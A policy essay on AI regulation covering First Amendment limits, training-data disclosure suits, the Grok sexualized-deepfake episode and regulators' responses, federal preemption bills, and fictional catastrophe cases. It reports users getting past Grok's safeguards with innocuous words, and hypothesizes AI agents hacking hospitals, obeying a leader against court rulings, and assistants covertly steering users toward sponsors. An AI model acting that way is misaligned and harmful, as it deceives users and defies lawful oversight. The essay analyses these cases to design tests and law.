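These cases concern people who use AI to make political media, and courts treat the result as those people's speech. When a chatbot answers a question, it is less clear whether the speaker is the user who wrote the prompt, the company that trained the model, or nobody. Even if nobody is speaking, the user may have a right to receive the answer.

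In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage of the case, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

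Companies have a better precedent in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show under its own content rules. An AI company that decides how its model should discuss politics could argue it does the same. But the justices left open whether the protection extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the protection would always cover decisions a company hands to AI.

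The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the AI researcher Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, because of the rights of the people who create and read it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude more narrowly that the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to create, but does not give the model speech rights of its own. They also think it probably does not protect model weights, and that even if it did, courts would probably accept a licensing system for dangerous models. Scher works for MIRI, which wants strict limits on AI development. The paper is about dangerous models in general, and a license that depended on how well a model argues about politics would be much harder to defend.

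Under *Moody*, First Amendment protection may depend on how a political slant arises. If the owner of a popular assistant ordered engineers to train it to favor one candidate, the owner could compare this to a newspaper's endorsement. If the slant arose by accident in training, the company would find it harder to argue that it had expressed anything. The company would therefore have a stronger free-speech defense for a deliberate slant, which is the greater danger to an election.

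Rulings in 2026 have not resolved the dispute. Minnesota banned companies from providing AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, and a judge refused to block the ban, partly because the company had waited so long to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026)). A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the ban would be much easier to defend than California's deepfake law because it does not restrict political speech.

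### Duties to assess and reduce a risk

A frontier law could require developers to study and reduce a risk without banning any speech, as the state acts already do for weapons and loss of control. The closest precedent for applying this approach to harmful content is discouraging.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, kept this requirement blocked, as DLA Piper's *The Ninth Circuit’s latest CAADCA ruling* (2026) recounts. The court objected that businesses had to give opinions about which content was harmful and then act as censors for the state. It treated the assessments as compelled speech even though they were confidential.

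A duty to assess "harmful manipulation" would face the same objection, because a developer would have to say which political persuasion is harmful. A duty to test whether a model will state a false election date is easier to defend, because the answer is factual and the state can probably punish that lie directly. Duties to assess weapons risks are even easier to defend, because they don't require developers to give an opinion about public debate.

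In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit also found that the same law's ban on "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, was probably too vague, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The court let other parts of the law take effect because the industry group NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for blocking them in every situation. *Moody* had clarified that standard by requiring courts to compare a law's constitutional and unconstitutional uses before striking it down as a whole. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* argues that California could keep the ban on manipulation and remove the vague words.

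Courts may also accept rules about how a product works more readily than rules about its content. In 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law restricting personalized social media feeds, finding that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that it infringed their First Amendment rights (Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*). A limit on how many fake accounts one AI agent may run would resemble that law more than a limit on what the accounts post would.

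### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. The main exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their products or services, as on food labels, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate goal and not too burdensome.

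*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows a limit of the exception. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. The Ninth Circuit ruled that requiring these reports was probably unconstitutional, because they went beyond facts about a product and made companies take positions on contested political questions. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the law was a transparency measure and did not require anyone to remove posts. California agreed in 2025 to stop enforcing that part of the law.

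An AI case now before the Ninth Circuit will show how far this reasoning extends. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal let the state keep enforcing the law while the case continues. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win but did not find it likely (MLex, 2026). He criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit took up xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

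The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports relaxed judicial review of laws like AB 2013. It argues that large developers control information about how their systems work, and that accurate facts about a commercial product help people make informed decisions. This argument works well for training data disclosures, because a company can list its sources without endorsing any opinion, but it is less convincing for a report on whether a model threatens democracy.

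In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California make companies report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). Business groups had challenged the emissions and financial-risk requirements as compelled speech. A company can measure its own emissions but has to forecast its financial risk from climate change. SB 53, California's existing frontier AI law, requires summaries of catastrophic risk that are also partly forecasts, so it carries some constitutional risk too.

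### Which rules are likely to survive

The table ranks seven rules from most to least likely to survive a challenge. The order is a judgment based on these cases, some of which are still on appeal.

| Rule | Chance of surviving | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the use of AI for fraud or deliberate lies about how to vote | High | The rule covers only speech that states can probably punish already |
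| Make developers report facts, such as test scores and influence operations they have found | Fairly good | The facts concern a product, though the AB 2013 appeal could change this |
| Make developers test for listed deceptive acts and reduce them | Uncertain | The list avoids opinions, but some acts on it may be legal |
| Require a small label on paid campaign ads that use realistic AI fakes | Uncertain | Courts accept "paid for by" notices but rejected broader AI labels |
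| Make developers assess "harmful manipulation" or "damage to democracy" | Low | Developers must give opinions on contested political questions |
| Ban deceptive political deepfakes | Very low | Courts have already rejected such bans in California and Hawaii |
| Block a model because it is too persuasive | Very low | The government would stop lawful arguments before anyone could hear them |

The rule proposed earlier for persuasion tests belongs in the third row. It would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if its list contained only false voting information, fraud and impersonation of officials. Inventing a quotation is often legal unless it defames someone, and anonymous campaigning has some constitutional protection, so a duty to stop a model from helping with either would be more open to challenge. A legislature could require developers to report how often a model does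 these things without requiring them to reduce the number.

The sample clause on damage to elections, courts and legislatures covers only "unlawful acts", so a developer would not have to judge whether lawful campaigning was harmful. But it would still have to predict whether an institution could "reliably" do its job, a prediction more like the forecasts that troubled the Ninth Circuit than like a test score.

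Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, so courts could uphold a disclosure rule in New York and strike down the same rule in California.

### Protection or exposure

Supporters of these limits worry more about the officials who would enforce a ban than about the lies it would target. In a filing in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the plaintiffs compared AB 2839 to the Sedition Act of 1798, which President John Adams's party used to prosecute its critics. The comparison is less far-fetched because Newsom attacked the parody video of Harris, his party's candidate, and then signed a law that could have covered it. Judge Park expected Hawaii's law to be one-sided in practice, because nobody would sue over a fake that helped them. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called her ruling an important victory for satirical commentary.

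Supporters of deepfake laws reply that the remedies courts prefer are too slow. According to the court's opinion in the Kohls case, California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. A defamation suit can take years, and the winner of the election may have finished a term before it ends. Some fakes also defame nobody, such as an invented news report that a flood has closed polling places, although a law against false voting information might cover that example.

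Judge Mendez answered that fact-checking and counter-speech were already working. He cited evidence about Community Notes, a system in which X's users add corrections to posts, and about Grok, xAI's chatbot. His answer is reasonable for a public video, which opponents can see and rebut, but poor for a private conversation with a chatbot, because nobody else knows what the chatbot said. Grok is also a questionable safeguard against manipulation by AI, since its owner could slant its answers.

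The First Amendment leaves voters most exposed to a company that secretly trains a popular assistant to favor one side. The government probably could not order the company to be neutral, but it might be able to require it to publish standard test results, such as how often the assistant gives false voting information or refuses to make each party's case. Journalists and rival campaigns could then respond to a slant they would otherwise struggle to detect.

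## Whether other laws deal with the harms left out

The narrow view of frontier AI law leaves the harms it excludes to other laws. Those laws already forbid employers to discriminate and companies to misuse medical records, and the First Amendment gives little protection to either practice. Privacy, consumer and discrimination law cover many rights harms, but competition and election law cover only a small part of the harm from concentration of power and damage to democracy. Most of these laws also apply after the harm has happened, and they mainly bind the deployer (the business that uses an AI system), not the company that trained the model.

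### Five fields of law

| Field | Strongest law | Recent case and result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The EU's GDPR | Italy fined the maker of the Replika chatbot €5 million in 2025 | Harm that involves no personal data |
| Consumer protection | The FTC Act and similar state laws | DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 in 2025 | Harm to people as voters |
| Discrimination | Federal and state civil rights laws | A judge let older job applicants sue Workday together in 2025 | Bias that no applicant can see |
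| Competition | US antitrust law and its European counterparts | Italy ordered Meta in December 2025 to stop excluding rival chatbots from WhatsApp | Power won by fair competition |
| Elections | State bans on deceiving voters about how to vote | A jury acquitted the man behind the fake Biden call in 2025 | Most other political lies |

**Privacy.** Italy's data protection authority found that Replika's developer, Luka, had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no effective age check. It fined Luka more than two years after first ordering the company to stop processing Italians' data. The GDPR can apply to developers as well as deployers, but it covers only personal data, and models in the British persuasion experiments were almost as persuasive without personal data as with it.

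Consumer protection law handles false advertising of AI products well. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the FTC ordered the company to pay and to stop making such claims without evidence. But consumer law offers little help when a chatbot misleads people about a political candidate.

California has gone further with companion chatbots. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise, to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and to remind known minors to take breaks. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law requires safeguards before anyone gets hurt, but it does not cover most general-purpose uses of AI.

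**Discrimination.** Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company after more than 100 rejections, and in May 2025 a federal judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue an age discrimination claim together. If they win, a software vendor could be liable for discrimination alongside its customers. The developer of a general-purpose model inside such software would be further removed from the hiring decision.

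Federal agencies have become less likely to bring cases over practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, which is how most AI bias works. In April 2025 President Trump told them to give low priority to enforcing the rules against such practices. States can still act, and in July 2025 Massachusetts got $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, partly over an underwriting model that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

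Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. But on May 14, 2026, before the act's main duties applied, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

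California's privacy agency has kept its rules on automated decisions. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must notify people, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. These duties also fall on the business making the decision.

Competition authorities can sometimes act before a rival disappears. After Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to shut out companies offering general-purpose chatbots, Italy's competition authority suspended the new terms while it investigated. But competition law does not cover power that a company wins fairly.

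New Hampshire prosecuted Steve Kramer, the consultant who commissioned a clone of President Biden's voice, for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognize it, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The federal government had fined him $6 million in 2024, but under a law about telephone caller ID. No election authority appears to have penalized an AI developer in 2025 or 2026, and courts have rejected several deepfake laws that might have covered such harms.

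### Grok's sexualized images

Specialized laws should handle sexual images of real people relatively well, because few people defend such images, many countries already ban some of them, and the victims are identifiable. In the case of the chatbot Grok, the developer was also easy to find, because Grok belongs to xAI, a sister company of the social media platform X, where many of the images appeared.

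The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people, on December 23 and 24, 2025. Users could already ask Grok to edit photographs. Some found that innocent-sounding words such as "paint" or "floss" got past the safeguards and made Grok produce explicit images. The companies said they began investigating on December 28.

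Estimates of the number of images vary:

- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.
- The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).
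- AI Forensics, another nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 images made between December 25 and January 1. Over half contained people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that the CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as in sexual positions, whether or not the person had agreed. The 3 million figure is therefore not a count of illegal images. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample. If the sample was random and the labels were right, the true figure for children probably lies between about 18,000 and 28,000, and even the low end is very large for less than two weeks.

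### How long regulators took

| Place | First formal step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on January 10 and 11 | Both restored access within about a month |
| United Kingdom | Opened a case against X on January 12 | Still open in October, with no finding |
| Canada | Opened cases against X and xAI on January 15 | Found a violation on June 11, but could not impose a fine |
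| European Union | Opened a case against X on January 26 | Still open on December 3 |

The CCDH's count ended on January 8, before any of these steps. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had contacted X on January 5 (Ofcom, 2026). That was quick for a regulator, but Grok was producing about 190 sexualized images a minute by the CCDH's estimate.

The fastest improvement came from xAI itself, which introduced restrictions on January 9 and 14 under public pressure. By January 13–14, the share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen to about 10%. But Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website in June. The images had not been removed even though SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, estimated its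 legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that people share, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one user. The regulator, Ofcom, therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. By October it had also set aside the part of its X investigation about children's access to harmful content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). X could still face a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue over illegal content.

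Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that Grok's sexualized deepfakes violated the country's privacy law, but he had no power to enforce it. X and xAI argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. Dufresne replied that the companies had built, hosted and sold access to the tool. The companies added safeguards but refused to suspend image generation until those safeguards worked. Bryant's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the changes cut sexualized deepfakes by half. Dufresne wanted the number near zero but said he could not force the companies to suspend image generation.

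The EU had a suitable law, the Digital Services Act, and the power to fine. The Act already required X to assess risks before the Grok scandal, but X avoided this duty by choosing what to include in its reports. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok, and that one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

Data protection regulators opened further cases. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026) began examining Grok's design and safeguards in February, and Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes an Irish investigation into whether xAI had processed personal data lawfully. These cases may lead to large fines, but they started after the images had spread.

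### Europe's ban on nudification apps

The EU amended the AI Act to prohibit selling, providing or using an AI system that generates realistic material of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (text quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is the same as for the AI Act's other banned uses.

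In practice, the EU ban on AI nudification apps requires providers to build in adequate safeguards, such as blocking harmful prompts or detecting abuse, before they offer a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban has no casualty, dollar or computing threshold, so one image of one person is enough for it to apply. It applies whether the system runs inside a social network or on its own website.

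Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had. Better enforcement against X might well have prevented much of the harm on that platform. But the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so a small company selling a nudification app would not have had that duty. The new ban covers such companies, but it took effect more than 11 months after the button launched, and it does not cover other degrading fakes, such as a realistic video of a schoolgirl confessing to a crime.

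### What a frontier law would have added

The three state frontier acts would not have helped. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, during the episode, but the images did not fit its definition of catastrophic risk, because users had asked Grok for them and the harm was neither mass casualties nor property damage. It is also unclear whether Grok's image generator took more than 10^26 operations to train.

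SB 53 might not have helped much even if its definition had included nonconsensual sexual images among the risks that developers must assess. Its transparency reports accompany new or substantially modified frontier models, but the surge followed a new button for an existing tool. xAI could also have rated the risk as low, as X did in Europe. The EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, leaves developers to decide whether such images are a systemic risk of their models.

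A useful rule would specify a test for whether a model will undress people in photographs. A tester can upload a photograph of a consenting adult, ask the model to undress the person in several hundred different ways, and count how often it complies. This is far easier than measuring a model's effect on an election. The rule would also have to require companies to repeat the test whenever they change how people can use a model, and to give the results to an outside auditor. An amended frontier law could include these requirements. A law on image generators could too, and it would also cover companies too small to be frontier developers.

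The Grok case therefore supports leaving this harm to specialized law, but weakens the claim that existing specialized law was already dealing with it. The argument for a frontier law remains stronger where a flaw in one model affects thousands of deployers.

### Prevention and redress

Redress works best when victims can get back what they lost. An overcharged customer can get $20 back, and a company that expects to repay everyone has less reason to overcharge. No court can recall every copy of a sexual image or undo an election after the winner has served a full term.

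The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main US federal law on intimate images, makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI fakes, without consent. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process, months after the Grok surge. Even with that process, victims have to know that an image exists before they can request its removal. Dufresne similarly said of Canadian plans to criminalize sexual deepfakes that "if you rely on criminal law, it's going to be reactive".

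Laws that apply only after harm occurs still prevent some of it by deterring companies. But deterrence needs a regulator that can identify the harm, reach the right company and impose a penalty that matters. Regulators often cannot identify diffuse harms, and they often cannot reach the right company when the harm involves a general-purpose model. Rules that apply before release avoid these problems, but they burden companies whose products might never have hurt anyone.

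### Whether those laws will survive

Other laws can deal with the omitted harms only while those laws remain in force. Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws wholesale. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the state law is already forbidden by federal law or the Constitution.

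The FTC offered one such theory in July 2026, in a proposed policy statement that says a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC responded that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast notes that neither the order nor the statement is a statute, and as of late November it was still unclear whether either would lead to a court ruling before Congress acts.

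Pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and before any court decided the cases, the state rewrote the law with fewer duties to prevent discrimination. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason, since Colorado had already delayed the law under pressure from business.

Bills in Congress are more selective about which laws they would displace.

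| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some rules on public disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation | Draft presented to lawmakers |

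A bipartisan federal draft would preempt some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would leave general laws and chatbot laws in place but could displace the frontier AI acts in California, New York and Illinois (DLA Piper, *US Federal*). Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

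The narrower FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and states' power over their own purchasing. California's rules on automated decisions and companion chatbots would therefore probably survive, as would most of the privacy, consumer and civil rights laws the narrow view relies on. However, courts could weaken these protections by reading "developer" broadly.

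Anthropic's draft targets much the same kinds of state rules, and Tech Times UK cautions against reading it as a ban on all state AI laws. The draft keeps the casualty and dollar thresholds, though Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino of Anthropic conceded it may be "time to re-evaluate thresholds".

These preemption proposals threaten attempts to widen the frontier acts more than they threaten older rights laws. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, New York probably could not add election manipulation to the risks developers must report, because that would be a new duty in a field reserved to Congress. The federal definition of risk would then limit what every state could require of developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that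 preemption is quick to enact, while the evaluation methods and qualified assessors that should replace state law could take years to build. In the meantime, companies might be subject to neither state law nor its replacement.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Democrats will control the next House. On November 19 its Democratic sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. States could then still define catastrophe more broadly, but someone would have to decide what "more protective" means, because a state law could cover a harm the federal bill leaves out, such as election manipulation, but protect less against each harm by requiring only a yearly report.

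## Five cases tested under four definitions of catastrophe

A judge deciding whether a state law was "more protective" than a federal one would have to know which harms each definition of catastrophe covers. In each of the five fictional cases below, a frontier model materially contributed to the harm.

- The election: in the last days of a national race, a campaign's chatbots move the margin by one point, and their candidate wins by half a point. The campaign breaks no law.
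- The leak: an AI agent at a chatbot company changes a storage setting by mistake, and strangers copy the intimate conversations of 40 million people. Nobody can prove a loss.
- The defiance: a country's highest court repeatedly orders the head of government to restore the passports of 6,000 critics. AI agents have replaced the passport office's staff, and they obey the leader's instruction to keep refusing. Eight months later the critics still cannot travel. Nobody has used violence.
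- The slanted assistant: an AI shopping assistant favors sellers who pay the company that runs it. Over two years, 100 million users each spend $15 more than they would have with neutral advice, or $1.5 billion in total.
- The hospital attack: an unsupervised AI agent breaks into several hospitals' networks in one night, and 60 patients die. This is the control, a case that almost everyone would call a catastrophe.

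This section applies four definitions to each case. The numeric definition comes from the three state acts. The named-harms list is the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's list of incidents to test for, with the "and" in its civil-liberties item read as "or". The institutions clause is the earlier sample clause on unlawful damage to elections, courts and legislatures, applied here on its own. The people-affected test covers grave harms that either affect more than 1 million people or are very hard to undo.

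### Results

| Case | Numeric definition | Named-harms list | Institutions clause | People-affected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | No deaths or property loss | Only if a foreign adversary ran the chatbots | No, because the campaign was lawful | No, because voters lost no right |
| Leak | No deaths, and probably no property loss | Yes, as a loss of control | No, because it harmed no covered institution | Probably, because it is permanent and grave for many people |
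| Defiance | No deaths or property loss | Probably, because critics cannot travel | Yes | Unclear |
| Slanted assistant | Probably not | Possibly, if honest sellers lose business | No, because it harmed no covered institution | No, because a refund can repair a $15 loss |
| Hospital attack | Yes | Yes, as a threat to critical infrastructure | No, because it harmed no covered institution | Yes, because death is permanent |

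The hospital attack meets each condition of the numeric definition. It killed 60 people, which is more than 50, it took place in one night and so is plausibly a single incident, and the agent carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But small changes to the facts could reverse the result. If a criminal had approved each step, the attack would no longer qualify. If the agent had moved from hospital to hospital over three weeks, a lawyer could argue that there were a dozen incidents with five deaths each. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines neither "incident" nor "cyberattack".

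The institutions clause misses the hospital attack because a hospital is not an election, court or legislature. Lawmakers would therefore have to add the clause to the numeric definition rather than replace the definition with it. The environmental treaty's "widespread, long-lasting or severe" test would be too broad without any limit on institutions or conduct, because all five cases would probably pass.

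Damage from the leak could reach $1 billion if a court treated each person's conversations as intangible property worth more than $25. But courts rarely treat personal information as the property of the person it describes, and an agent's mistake with a storage setting is neither a cyberattack nor a theft. The named-harms list covers the leak because the agent did something its operators did not intend, which has little to do with privacy. If the agent had followed a careless instruction exactly, the leak might not count, because civil liberties mainly protect people from governments.

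The election case would take an enormous operation. In the experiments on American voters, the margin moved by roughly three votes for every 100 conversations. Moving it by one point in a country with 150 million voters means moving it by 1.5 million votes, which would take about 50 million conversations, or one for every three voters. This case is also the hardest to classify. None of the definitions covers it as described, even though the chatbots decided who governs. That is probably right if the chatbots used honest arguments, since campaigns exist to persuade people. If they had instead sent false voting dates to enough people to decide the race, the institutions clause would probably apply.

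### Why a $1.5 billion loss may not count

The slanted assistant costs its users $1.5 billion, which is above the $1 billion threshold, but the case could still fail on three other conditions of the numeric definition.

The company's weakest defense is that nobody lost property, because users received the products they paid for and only made poor purchases. But victims of fraud often receive something in return, and the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1804. Theft by False Pretense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines property to include money.

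The "single incident" condition is a bigger obstacle. Under California law, several thefts count as one, and their losses are added together, if they follow "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan", as the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2356* (2022) explains. In the 1961 case behind this rule, the state's highest court treated a series of welfare payments as one large theft after a woman lied once about her household's income to get them. In 2014 the same court refused to combine the fraudulent sales of 20 motorcycles and similar vehicles, because each sale involved a separate fraudulent act. The assistant resembles both cases, since one business decision produced millions of separate answers. A law signed in August 2024 made clear that prosecutors can add up related thefts from different victims, according to BillTrack50 (2024), a legislation tracker.

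The frontier acts do not use this rule. California deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from its bill, and a court would probably read that as a decision to exclude losses that build up over time.

The list of covered conduct may be the hardest condition to meet. It includes theft by false pretense, which requires that a person knowingly and intentionally deceive an owner and that the owner hand over property as a result. But the assistant might never say anything false. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer a user toward a product that benefits the seller. Silence about the payments is a false pretense only if the company had a duty to disclose them.

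The theft must also happen without meaningful human oversight, and if managers designed the slant, humans were overseeing it. If the slant arose by accident in training, no human intended to deceive anyone, so a lawyer would have to show that the model's own conduct amounted to knowing deception. The case is likely to fail either way.

Leaving it out may matter less than the total suggests, because consumer law already deals with losses like these. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon agreed to refund $1.5 billion to about 35 million people, up to $51 each, and to pay a $1 billion penalty. The FTC had accused it of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it difficult to cancel. The case took two years to settle, and by September 2026 Amazon had paid more than $845 million of the refunds, according to the FTC.

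### Testing a shopping assistant before release

A developer could have found out before release how readily its model would slant advice. In one experiment in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 23 models acted as travel assistants for a site with sponsors. Each had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price, and most recommended the sponsored flight.

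Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with 12 models, two of them from the original study. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81% across models. When users asked for a neutral comparison table first, the average fell to 1%. A user who suspects a slant can easily ask for a table, but few people would think to do so.

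Slanted advice can also harm some users much more than an average of $15 suggests. If 2 million people each overpaid by $750 for one flight, the total would again be $1.5 billion. In another of Maier and colleagues' tests, the operator told the model to promote payday lenders, and a user said they were in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. Under the people-affected test, a debt that causes someone to lose their home might be grave even though a $15 overcharge is not.

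These tests measure what a model recommends. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored and asked 2,012 people to pick a book. Of those who used a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Labeling the books as sponsored and warning people in advance lowered the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and few people could identify what it had promoted. The books were free to participants, so the study shows that a chatbot can redirect choices but not how much money slanted recommendations would cost.

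An auditor who checked only the final recommendation could miss some bias. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an assistant that asks mainly about the feature on which the sponsored product is best. For example, if a sponsor wants to advertise its camera's zoom, the assistant asks how much zoom the user needs, never asks about battery life, and then recommends the best camera for those answers. A tester would catch this by running the assistant with simulated shoppers whose full preferences are known and checking how often each one ends up with the wrong product.

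Small technical choices can also change the result. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight test, a limit on the length of the grading model's output cut the measured rate to 4.7%, compared with about 65% implied by the original results. A law that required such a test would need to specify the software as well as the method, because otherwise a developer could report a low score without lying.

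### Defiance and ordinary politics

The institutions clause covers the head of government who ignores the courts, but not most ordinary political fights. Refusing to obey a final ruling is unlawful. The damage is long-lasting because it has continued for more than six months and no further appeal is available. It is severe if the court can no longer reliably protect people's legal rights. Severity is the hardest element to show because the court still decides other cases, but it becomes easier to show with each ruling the leader ignores.

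Three more familiar disputes would not count under the institutions clause. In the first, a government loses a case, obeys the ruling and appeals, which breaks no law. In the second, it misses a court deadline by three weeks and then complies, so ordinary procedures repair the damage. In the third, it persuades the legislature to let police put AI cameras on every street, which may be alarming but is lawful unless a court decides otherwise. The camera law could count under the named-harms list, because it might be a "significant erosion of civil liberties". Officials would then have to decide whether a policy that voters had supported was an adverse incident.

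The people-affected test is hard to apply to the defiance case because it is unclear whom to count. The leader has directly harmed 6,000 people, far fewer than 1 million, and a new government could return their passports in a week. Counting everyone who relies on the courts would include the whole country.

The institutions clause also has a serious gap. A leader who first persuaded the legislature to take passport cases away from the courts could refuse the same 6,000 people lawfully.

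Before selling agents to a government, a developer could test whether they follow orders that a court has forbidden. A tester would give an agent an instruction from a senior official and a final court ruling against it, repeat this with several hundred rulings, and count how often the agent obeyed the official. The test should also include rulings that a higher court has suspended, because an agent that refused an instruction because of a suspended ruling would be obstructing a lawful government.

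### A false alarm under each definition

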